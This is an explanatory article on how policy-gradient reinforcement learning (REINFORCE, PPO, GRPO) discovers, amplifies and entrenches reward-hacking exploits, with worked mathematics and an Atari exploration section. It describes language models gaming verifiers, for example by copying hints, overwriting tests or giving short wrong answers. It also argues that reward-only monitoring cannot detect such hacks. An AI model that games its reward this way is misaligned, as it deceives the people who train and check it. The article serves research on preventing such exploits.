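# How policy-gradient reinforcement learning finds exploits and spreads them

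## How policy-gradient training learns from its own samples

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program tries something, the result receives a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that engineers have used on video games and simulated robots, and now use to train language models on mathematics and code. Sometimes this training produces an exploit, which is behaviour that earns a high score without doing the intended task.

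Policy-gradient training sometimes permanently misses a huge reward and sometimes finds a loophole within a hundred updates, mainly because it generates its own training data. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games. After 40 million frames of play, all three averaged zero points on Venture, while the weakest of them on Atlantis averaged more than 700,000. A loophole can be much easier to find than a point in Venture. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for correct answers and also for short ones. On a remainder problem that takes about 200 tokens (word fragments) to work through, the trained model gave an eight-token wrong answer with no working.

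### The gradient

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as a game episode or a written answer. Each rollout earns a reward, but whether a reward of ten points is good depends on the game. Training therefore subtracts a baseline from the reward, typically an estimate of what the policy earns on average in that situation. The difference is the advantage, A, which is positive if the rollout beat the baseline and negative if it fell short.

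Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, set out the basic algorithm and named it REINFORCE. After each trial, every weight in the network moves by a learning rate, times the reward minus the baseline, times the derivative of the log-probability of whatever the network actually did. Williams proved that these moves, averaged over the network's random choices, point uphill in expected reward. In modern notation the direction is

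E[ A · ∇ log π(y) ]

where π(y) is the probability of rollout y under the policy, and ∇ log π(y) is the change in the network's parameters that would make y more likely. E is an average over rollouts that the policy itself produces. In words: sample some attempts, push up the probability of each one in proportion to how far it beat the baseline, and push down those that fell short.

This average is a sum over every possible rollout y, each weighted by its probability π(y). Training estimates the sum from a finite batch of sampled rollouts, and a rollout that isn't in the batch is never scored. An answer with a one-in-a-million probability therefore usually contributes nothing to the update, however large its reward would have been. Williams called search a necessary part of any reinforcement learning, and in REINFORCE the search comes entirely from randomness in the learner's own output.

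### PPO and GRPO

Rollouts take a lot of time and compute to generate, so engineers would like to take several update steps on each batch, but the plain policy gradient tends to overshoot when they do. Schulman and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) to address this. PPO divides the probability that the new policy gives a sampled action by the probability that the old policy gave it when generating the data. With the usual clipping setting of 0.2, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good action's ratio above 1.2 or lowering a bad action's ratio below 0.8. For a good action that started at 1%, raising its probability past 1.2% therefore earns no more credit on that batch. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random play gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82, while the version with no clipping or penalty averaged −0.39.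 *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping only removes the incentive to move the ratio past these limits, so the ratio can still go past them. Clipping also doesn't affect which actions are sampled for the batch.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipping and changes the baseline. PPO estimates its baseline with another network, often about as large as the policy, which is a heavy cost for language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 of them in *DeepSeekMath*), takes the group's mean reward as the baseline, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

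A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. For a pass-or-fail reward, *ThinkPrior* (2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of answers. At a success rate of 5% and eight answers, all the rewards are the same in about two groups in three. The division also cancels the scale of the rewards, so if one answer in eight succeeds, its advantage is the same whether success earns a reward of 1 or 1,000. Advantages do depend on how rare an outcome is within the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that they grow where nearly all answers fail or nearly all succeed, so a lone success among failures is strongly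 reinforced.

Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current policy, and off-policy when they come from another source, such as an older policy, another model or a person. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update after each round of sampling, which is on-policy. PPO's later steps on a batch are mildly off-policy, because the policy has changed since it produced the data. Samples from more distant sources can contain behaviour that the current policy would hardly ever produce, so they offer a way around the sampling limit. In *Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues took an intermediate approach. They showed a model its failed answer and the criteria it had missed, had the model revise it, and trained on the revision together with ordinary rollouts. In a separate check on 500 health questions, guided attempts passed more often than the same number of unguided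 ones. Q-learning, a rival family of methods that estimates the value of each action, can also learn from off-policy data. In the planning tasks of *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), it preserved output diversity that basic policy gradient lost.

### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions, and an entropy bonus is a small extra reward for spreading it more evenly. Schulman and colleagues recommended the bonus to maintain exploration and used it in their Atari runs, where PPO still scored zero on Venture. The bonus keeps the policy trying individual rare actions, but scoring in a hard game presumably takes a long sequence of right actions, and more randomness at every step can interrupt that sequence as easily as complete it. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in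 language models. When they forced extra branching at the tokens where the model was least certain, the model passed fewer of the health questions than it did with ordinary random sampling.

A KL penalty counteracts this by reducing the reward as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, multiplied by a coefficient β. It slows both exploits and exploration, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An answer whose original probability is exactly zero therefore stays at zero. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) uses this formula to argue that training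 mostly reweights what the model could already do.

With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and with β at 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, the multiplier is e^25, or about 72 billion. (GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change the exponent but barely affect the conclusion.) If a one-in-a-billion exploit were the only way to pass, the best policy under this objective would choose it about 72 times for every failure. Real networks seldom give any output a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty does little to keep such an exploit out of the trained policy. It stays out mostly because training never samples it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result: for any fixed β, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if the reward gap between that strategy and the runner-up is large enough.

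### Behaviour that nobody samples can still drift

A behaviour absent from the batch has no term of its own in the gradient, but the terms for other behaviours can still change its probability, because probabilities sum to one and all behaviours share the same network.

A language model gives every option a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Zhang and colleagues show how one sample changes the logits. Rewarding a token raises its logit and lowers all the others, and penalising it does the reverse. Suppose a model chooses between a common wrong answer at 60%, another answer at 39.9% and an exploit at 0.1%. If it samples the wrong answer and training penalises that answer with an advantage of −1 and a step size of 0.1, the second answer rises to about 41.8% and the exploit rises to 0.1007%. In general, a penalty raises each alternative's logit in proportion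 to its current probability, and *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves that the most likely alternative always receives the largest increase.

Penalising failures can improve a model, though mainly by strengthening what it had already partly learned. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model by penalising only its wrong answers, and its accuracy still rose to about the level reached with PPO and GRPO. They suggest that the probability removed from wrong answers moved to answers the model was already fairly likely to give.

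Drift can also lower a token's probability. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) simulated a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct, and varied the number of samples per step from 4 to 51,200. With few samples, some correct tokens lost probability even though the reward favoured them, but these losses disappeared when the number of samples was very large.

Shared parameters carry the effect further, from one answer to another and from one prompt to the next. Huang and colleagues give a formula for it. When training updates on rollout j, the log-probability of rollout i changes by approximately

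learning rate × advantage of j × (∇ log π(i) · ∇ log π(j))

The last factor measures how strongly the two rollouts pull the network's parameters in the same direction. If it is positive, rewarding j also makes i more likely, even if i has never been sampled. Among a model's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems, pairs that used the same method were far more strongly coupled than pairs that used different ones. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, found that each of two language models computes surprisingly similar internal features for different texts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in the other (1 would mean identical direction). When features overlap that much, one component of each update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. An exploit could plausibly start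 this way, becoming more likely because training has already rewarded a milder trick, but its own reward has no effect until it appears in a rollout.

### Reward hacking

Designers can rarely score exactly what they want, so training uses a proxy reward, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. The true reward would measure what they actually want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if the proxy ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. Reward hacking occurs when optimising such a proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

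Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the proxy and true reward are a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, the pair is unhackable. But Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose at random, with any probabilities, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant, which would make that reward useless for training.

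In principle, then, nearly every proxy worth using is hackable. But the definition concerns which policies exist, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path training takes through them. For a policy-gradient method, that path matters most, because a bad policy that scores well does no harm if sampling never leads there. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) later used a different threshold, counting a case as reward hacking only when the optimised policy does worse on the true reward than the base policy it started from. Everyday usage is looser and covers any run in which a model learns or uses exploits, so that proxy reward climbs while true reward stalls or falls.

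### Discovery, amplification, entrenchment

An exploit develops in three stages, and it can stall at any of them. In discovery, the exploit first appears in a rollout and receives a reward. In amplification, repeated updates increase its probability. In entrenchment, the exploit is so common that the policy hardly samples anything else, and training no longer corrects it.

Amplification can look almost automatic. Li and colleagues analysed a toy policy with a hard-working option, a lazy option and a useless one. The policy initially chose the hard-working option 45% of the time and the lazy one 5%. The lazy option had a higher average reward, 1.10 against 1.01 for the hard-working one, when rewards for correctness and brevity were added together. Under GRPO, the hard-working option became more likely at first, but the policy eventually chose only the lazy one. They prove that the policy ends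 up there from any starting point. However, their calculation follows the average update, in which every option counts in proportion to its probability, so it doesn't cover discovery. A real run with finite batches can fail to sample the lazy option at all.

Exploits can become entrenched because GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards. Once all eight answers to a prompt use the exploit and pass, their rewards are equal and their advantages are zero. If the designers then repair the checker, all eight answers fail, the rewards are equal again, and GRPO still has nothing to learn from until an honest answer turns up by chance, though a KL penalty may slowly pull the policy back. Huang and colleagues offer some evidence that training narrows a policy this far even without an exploit. They prove, under conditions meant to match ordinary training, that GRPO and two related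 algorithms concentrate probability on a single strategy per problem. In their experiments on two model families, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly under all five training recipes they tried. They studied legitimate strategies for solving mathematics problems, so applying the result to exploits is an extrapolation, but the mechanism doesn't depend on whether the strategy is legitimate.

Four questions bring out the differences between one case and another:

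- How likely was the exploit at the start? Its starting rate is the share of rollouts that show it before reinforcement learning begins.
- What brought it within reach? It might be sheer volume of sampling, a related behaviour that training already rewarded, or examples and hints from outside.
- How fast did it grow once it had earned its first rewards?
- What stopped it, if anything did?

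## The arithmetic of a rare exploit

A toy example is enough to put numbers on discovery and amplification. Take a policy that answers a single prompt and has two behaviours. The exploit pays 1 and starts at probability p = 0.001, and the alternative pays 0 and takes the other 99.9%. Each behaviour has its own logit, and a softmax (the standard formula for turning logits into probabilities) gives

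p = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where a is the exploit's logit and b is the alternative's. One in a thousand is a realistic starting rate: a test-overwriting loophole in one coding experiment started at 0.09%.

### The chance of a first hit

If each sample contains the exploit with probability p, then N independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one contains it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^N.

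| Samples (N) | Average number of hits, p = 0.001 | Chance of a hit, p = 0.001 | Chance of a hit, p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| 256 | 0.26 | 22.6% | 0.026% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

Sixteen samples could be one GRPO group, 256 could be a batch of sixteen prompts, and 10,000 is about 40 such batches. So a one-in-a-thousand exploit will almost certainly turn up early in a run of ordinary length, while a one-in-a-million exploit probably won't. For any small p, the chance of seeing the exploit at least once passes 50% after roughly 0.7/p samples, which is 693 samples for the one-in-a-thousand exploit.

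The formula assumes that the exploit works on every prompt and that p stays fixed during the search. If the exploit works on only one prompt in a hundred, only the rollouts on those prompts count towards N. And p can drift before the first hit.

### How fast the exploit grows

How fast the exploit grows after that depends on the update rule. It's easiest to start with the exact average update, as if the policy drew infinitely many samples at every step. Under the plain policy gradient, each logit moves at a rate equal to the behaviour's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the mean reward. Only the exploit pays, so the mean reward is p. The exploit's logit rises at p(1 − p), the other logit falls at the same rate, and the gap between them widens at 2p(1 − p). A softmax probability changes at p(1 − p) times the rate at which the gap widens, so

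dp/dt = 2p²(1 − p)²

While the exploit is rare, its growth is proportional to p squared. One factor of p appears because the policy seldom samples the exploit. The other appears because raising the logit of a rare behaviour adds very little to its probability. Integrating from a starting rate p₀ up to one half gives

t = ½ [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

For p₀ = 0.001, this is about 506 units of time. Nearly half of that time passes during the first doubling, from 0.1% to 0.2%.

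The natural policy gradient is a variant that measures the size of an update by how much the policy's output probabilities change, instead of how much its parameters change. For a softmax policy, as Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, explain, the exact natural update simply adds each behaviour's reward to its logit. The gap then widens at a constant rate of 1, however rare the exploit is:

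dp/dt = p(1 − p)

The time to reach one half is ln(999), or about 7 units.

The units here are the step size multiplied by the number of updates. They are for comparing methods on the same toy problem and are not training steps. A real run's speed also depends on its learning rate, optimiser and mix of prompts, and the same step size moves the policy by different amounts under the two rules.

The plain gradient can be much slower still when the reward depends on a sequence of choices. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of states with at most three actions in each. They gave the algorithm exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, so neither unlucky sampling nor a bad start could cause a delay. Each state on the main chain still took at least about T^1.5 updates to learn, where T is the number needed for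 the state two places earlier. Ignoring constants, 1,000 updates would become about 32,000 two states later and 5.6 million two states after that. They designed the chain as a worst case, but learning an exploit with many steps is presumably slowed by a milder version of the same problem. Natural gradient methods have a much better guarantee, because the known bound on the number of updates they need doesn't depend on the number of states.

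### Speed can prevent discovery

The natural gradient's advantage depends on exact gradients, and Mei and colleagues show that the method can fail badly when the policy learns from samples. A faster update rule therefore doesn't always make exploits more dangerous.

Suppose the common behaviour earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 0. The exploit still has the higher reward, and the exact natural gradient would raise its probability to one half in about 14 units. In the sampled version that Mei and colleagues analyse, the update divides the reward by the probability of the sampled behaviour and adds the result to that behaviour's logit. With a step size of 1, each draw of the common behaviour raises its logit by about 0.5 and multiplies the exploit's odds by about 0.61. The exploit becomes rarer so quickly that, even with unlimited draws, the chance of ever sampling it is about 1 in 400.

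Mei and colleagues use a quantity called the committal rate, which measures how fast the probability of all other behaviours shrinks if the policy happens to sample the same behaviour at every step. Under the plain gradient, this probability shrinks like 1/t, a committal rate of 1, which is slow enough that the policy will eventually sample something else. Under the natural gradient, it shrinks exponentially, so the policy may never sample anything else again. Mei and colleagues prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior behaviour. An algorithm can therefore either be guaranteed to reach the best policy, at a rate no better than 1/t, or converge faster and risk settling on the wrong behaviour. Only information from outside the samples, such as a baseline that someone has set between the best and second-best rewards,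 avoids this trade-off.

Mei and colleagues assume positive rewards without noise, and the details of their analysis don't carry over to every method. GRPO avoids the problem they describe because it makes no update when every answer in a group earns 0.5. But they argue that PPO inherits the problem from the natural gradient, and that this helps explain why results vary so much with the random seed. If so, one run can find an exploit that another run with the same settings never finds.

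### A lone success under GRPO

With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's growth rate falls between the plain and natural gradients. Suppose one answer in a group of G succeeds. The mean reward is 1/G and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G, so the success gets an advantage of

(1 − 1/G) / (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

and each failure gets −1/√(G − 1). In a group of 16, that is 3.87 for the success and −0.26 for each failure. While the exploit is rare, nearly every group that contains it contains it once, so it grows about 3.87 times as fast as under the plain gradient and reaches one half in about 130 units.

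In a very large group, the share of successes is close to p, and a success gets an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), which is 31.6 at the starting rate. The growth law becomes dp/dt = 2[p(1 − p)]^1.5, and the time falls to about 32 units. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes this effect as a change of objective from p, which the plain gradient maximises, to arcsin √p, which large-group GRPO in effect maximises. Both objectives increase with p, so they have the same best policy, but arcsin √p is far steeper near zero.

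| Update rule | Growth rate while p is small | Time to one half from 0.001 | Time to one half from 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2p² | 506 | 500,000 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 7.7p² | about 130 | about 130,000 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2p^1.5 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Natural gradient | p | 7 | 14 |

"Very large" means large enough to contain many hits, which at p = 0.001 takes many thousands of answers. In groups of 16, the exploit's probability rises in occasional jumps, which the averages hide. Only about one group in 63 contains a hit. With a step size of 1, a single hit raises the probability from 0.10% to 0.16%, and then there's usually another long wait. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when a group has only one success, all the update's information about success comes from that answer, so nothing averages out its quirks.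 GRPO reinforces the answer's phrasing and formatting along with the exploit.

When the exploit's probability is p = 0.001, 98.4% of groups of 16 contain only failures and produce no update. The same figure applies once the exploit is entrenched. If it has grown to 99.9% by the time the designers repair the checker, the honest behaviour is down to 0.1%, the same probability the exploit started with, so 98.4% of groups again produce no update.

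A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the growth in between. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards and a penalty of strength β, on the assumption that each round of training finds the best policy for that round's objective. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the success rate after each round is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · e^(−1/(β√(p(1 − p)))))

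where p₀ is the starting rate and p is the rate after the previous round. Mroueh proves that any rate at which this process settles is higher than the starting rate. With p₀ = 0.001 and β = 1, the formula gives more than 99.99% after a single round. With β = 5 it gives roughly 35%, then about 0.15%, and it keeps jumping up and down, as Mroueh also found. Nothing in the proof depends on how an answer succeeded, so it covers an exploit that fools the checker just as well as a correct solution.

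Real training is much slower than this. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with β = 0.1. At that value, the formula predicts a success rate close to 100% for almost any problem whose starting rate is above zero. Over one pass through the training data, the average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. Success rates that started at zero barely rose, which fits both the formula and the arithmetic of discovery.

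### Does GRPO resist reward hacking?

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found less reward hacking with GRPO than with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This is unexpected if GRPO magnifies rare successes, because it should then spread exploits faster than methods that don't.

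In one experiment, researchers trained models that answer questions about images, using a reward designed to be exploited. The reward was 5 for one exact sentence of refusal, 1 for any other reply containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a deduction for long replies. Rewarding near misses made it easy for the models to reach the exact sentence. A larger model then judged whether each reply was a hack. Across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate was 48–53% under GRPO and 67–68% under RLOO. Under DAPO, a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower clipping limits, the rate fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest, slightly below the rate under GRPO.

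Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalisation dilutes extreme rewards. The advantages in a group of eight, the size they used, support this:

| Rewards in the group | Advantage of a top answer, RLOO | Advantage of a top answer, GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One 1, seven 0s | 1 | 2.65 |
| One 5, seven −1s | 6 | 2.65 |
| Four 5s, four −1s | 3.43 | 1 |

In a group of eight, GRPO gives a lone success an advantage of √7, or 2.65, whatever the reward's scale, while RLOO's advantage grows with the gap between the rewards. GRPO's advantage is therefore larger when the rewards are 0 and 1, but RLOO's is larger when they are −1 and 5. With those second rewards, RLOO's advantage is still larger when half the group has found the exact sentence. So the experiment doesn't conflict with the √(G − 1) result.

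Reward scale may not be the whole explanation, because the RLOO runs also put the KL penalty inside the reward, and many optimisers, including Adam, partly cancel differences in gradient scale. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO as the safest choice when a reward might be unreliable. That advice seems too broad, because the comparison used a very large reward for the exploit, whereas most checkers for mathematics and code only pass or fail an answer.

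### An honest competitor

So far the exploit has had no rival that earns as much. Suppose the policy also has an honest behaviour that pays 1, alongside useless behaviour that pays 0. The mean reward J is now p_exploit + p_honest. Under the plain gradient the exploit's logit rises at p_exploit(1 − J) and the honest one at p_honest(1 − J), so the log of their ratio changes at

d/dt ln(p_exploit / p_honest) = (p_exploit − p_honest)(1 − J)

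When two behaviours earn the same reward, the policy samples the more common one more often, so training reinforces it more and widens its lead. An exploit that appears in 0.1% of samples therefore falls further behind honest solutions that appear in 10%, but pulls further ahead of honest solutions that appear in 0.01%. This makes hard tasks, where honest successes are scarce, more dangerous than easy ones.

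The factor 1 − J slows changes in both behaviours when the mean reward J is high. At a mean reward of 0.95, the ratio changes 16 times more slowly than at 0.2 for the same difference between the two probabilities. This slows the growth of a rare exploit in a mostly honest policy, but it also slows the exploit's removal.

GRPO gives both behaviours the same advantage, so the more common one still gains on the rarer one, although in large groups the factor is √((1 − J)/J) instead of 1 − J. Under the exact natural gradient, both logits rise by the same amount and the ratio doesn't change. The more common behaviour therefore gains because of how the plain gradient and GRPO interact with a softmax, since the reward doesn't favour either behaviour.

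Assuming that the exploit and the honest behaviour earn equal rewards favours the honest behaviour, because honest attempts at a hard task often fail. Suppose they succeed half the time, for an average reward of 0.5, while the exploit always earns 1. Early on, useless answers keep the mean reward well below 0.5, so honest attempts score above the mean and, because they are common, quickly become more frequent. Once they have displaced the useless answers, the mean reward reaches about 0.5 and honest attempts no longer have an advantage, but the exploit still beats the mean by 0.5. The toy policy in *Multi-Reward Hacking* followed this course. A run can therefore improve honestly for a long time, and an exploit can still begin to spread later if the policy occasionally samples it.

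### Shared parameters

In these examples, each behaviour has its own logit. In a neural network, behaviours share parameters, so rewarding honest programs can also make an exploit more likely. A rare exploit could then become more likely relative to a more common honest solution, which the formula for separate logits rules out.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when this happens. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training in which an automatic checker (the verifier) gives the reward. They divide answers into correct ones, hacks (wrong answers that the verifier accepts) and rejected ones. For each group, let s be the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of that group, and let q be the hacked share, meaning the fraction of accepted answers that are hacks. If the verifier accepts every correct answer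 and training follows the exact gradient, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_hack − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected) + q‖s_hack − s_correct‖² > 0

Moya and colleagues call the term containing q the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so this term is never negative, and it increases with q if the directions stay the same. The other term, which they call correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, correct programs might differ from rejected ones mainly in handling the test inputs properly, while the hacks have the expected outputs for those inputs written in. Training the model to handle the test inputs might then help the hacks most of all. Leakage can also be negative, in which case rewarding correct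 answers holds the hacks back.

With separate logits, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, so the hacked share grows only when it is above one half. As before, the more common behaviour gains. Shared parameters move the one-half threshold. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues where the answers shared features, the hacked share grew from a starting value of 0.3. Correctness rose at first because the policy produced more accepted answers of both kinds, then fell when the shift towards hacks outweighed that gain. Correctness rose for as long as they recorded it when the hacked share started at 0.1, and fell from the start when it began at 0.5.

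The condition applies to a single moment. The directions change as the network learns, so a share that is growing now may shrink later. The condition also applies to exact gradients, so, like the growth laws above, it doesn't cover discovery.

### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no amount of data from the training run is enough by itself to detect this process. They compare two worlds with the same verifier, initial model and random choices. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. The verifier gives identical rewards in both, so training makes identical updates and produces identical samples, gradients and logs. A monitor that sees only those records must reach the same verdict in both worlds, so it is wrong in one of them.

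A similar argument limits attempts to correct the training. If the accepted answers include both correct answers and hacks, swapping which are correct and which are hacks again leaves the records unchanged. Any adjustment that reduces hacks in one case therefore reduces correct answers in the other. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, which bounds how far the probability of hacks can move from its starting value but can't favour correct answers over hacks, because it contains no information about which is which.

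These results concern guarantees that hold for every possible task, so they don't rule out monitoring that works in practice. A monitor with knowledge of the task can detect that an answer is wrong, but that knowledge has to come from a source other than the verifier's rewards.

To test the theory on a language model, Moya and colleagues had Qwen2-0.5B replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a table of rules. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Every prompt also contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass the check by copying the hint instead of doing the task. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers per prompt. On test prompts, the share of answers the verifier accepted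 rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repeats.

The exploit took over after only 320 sampled answers. But the experiment tested only amplification, because hacks already made up 39.1% of answers when GRPO began. Hacks were also more common than correct answers then, so the rule for separate logits also predicts that the exploit would take over, and the experiment doesn't show how much leakage contributed.

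In the same setup, a little outside information made a large difference. Starting from the same model, Moya and colleagues checked a random quarter of the accepted answers for true correctness, about 72 per run, and adjusted each update to make the hacks they found less likely. Correctness rose to 95.2%, or 97.2% when they checked every accepted answer. With a simpler adjustment that didn't try to preserve the growth in acceptance, the model learned more slowly but ended about as high, so the correctness labels probably mattered more than the exact form of the correction.

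## Montezuma's Revenge and CoastRunners, a hard goal and an easy loophole

The toy policy in the last section needed one lucky sample to find its exploit. In many games, a policy needs a long run of lucky samples to reach the first reward, and the chance of that run is the product of the chances of each sample in it. The best-known case is Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game in the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test learning programs.

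### The first room

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player scores no points until it reaches a key. To get there, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the player must climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole, jump onto a raised platform, climb down a second ladder, walk left, jump over an enemy and climb a third ladder. The player loses a life by falling from a platform or touching the enemy, a rolling skull. After getting the key, the player must go back and use it to open one of two doors. All of this happens in the first of 24 rooms. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), which still uses the game as a test, reports that a player must visit at least 15 rooms to pass the first level.

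In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) express the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of getting past five stages: the first ladder, the rope, the second ladder, the skull and the last ladder. If a random player had a 10% chance at each stage, it would get the key on average once in 100,000 attempts.

The blind cliff walk is a simpler game. At each step the player chooses between two actions. One leads to the next step, and the other leads off the cliff and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. A player choosing at random makes 10 correct choices in a row once in 1,024 attempts, and 30 in a row about once in a billion. At a thousand attempts per second, the player would complete a 30-step walk about once every 12 days and a 40-step walk about once every 35 years.

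Random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns the reward for reaching the key about once in half a million steps, which is about as rare as making 18 correct choices in a row. Partial progress earns nothing, so a player that dies on the last ladder scores zero, just like one that falls off the first platform. Both attempts therefore get the same advantage, and the policy gradient doesn't favor either.

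### How DQN, A3C and PPO did

Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a form of Q-learning, not a policy-gradient method like A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) or PPO. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally takes a random one, a rule called ε-greedy. All three methods rely on randomness to find a first reward.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, sorted the Atari games by how hard they are to explore and put seven in the hardest class, where rewards are sparse and ε-greedy exploration isn't enough. They reported these average scores after 200 million frames, or about 38 days of continuous play:

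| Game | DQN | A3C | A3C with a novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 30.6 | 0 | 27.3 |
| Gravitar | 43 | 205 | 246 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.02 | 0.06 | 142.5 |
| Pitfall! | −84 | −9 | −156 |
| Private Eye | 70 | 95 | 100 |
| Solaris | 806 | 2,157 | 2,176 |
| Venture | 55 | 0 | 0 |

PPO's zero on Venture, from Schulman and colleagues, came after only a fifth as many frames.

The scores of 0.02 and 0.06 are small but not zero. The key is worth 100 points, so A3C's average of 0.06 corresponds to one key in about 1,700 games. The policy did occasionally sample the behaviour, but training still failed to amplify it. Based on the toy model, one reason may be that a rare behaviour grows under the plain gradient in proportion to the square of its probability. Another is presumably that one success reinforces all of the hundreds of actions in the game, most of which had nothing to do with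 reaching the key.

### Bonuses for novelty

An exploration bonus is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, which gives training something to reinforce on the way to the key. The obvious method is to count how often the agent has seen each screen and give a smaller bonus each time, but moving objects make exact repeats rare, so the counts stay near zero.

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the count with a pseudo-count. They trained a density model, which assigns each screen a probability based on the screens the agent has already seen. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ is the probability after one more viewing, the pseudo-count is

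N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

N̂ is close to zero for a new kind of screen, because seeing it once multiplies its probability many times over, and large for a familiar screen, because seeing it again barely changes its probability. The bonus in the main experiment was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for an entirely new screen and 0.005 for one with a pseudo-count of 100.

With this bonus, a version of DQN reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, compared with two without it. Its average score was 2,461 after 50 million frames and 3,439 after 100 million, and one run consistently reached 6,600. A3C gained less. Its score of 142.5 in the table comes from runs that treated every lost life as the end of an episode, and when Bellemare and colleagues dropped that rule, the average rose to 1,127. In the table, the bonus greatly improved scores on Freeway and Montezuma's Revenge,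 did not help on Venture and lowered the score on Pitfall!.

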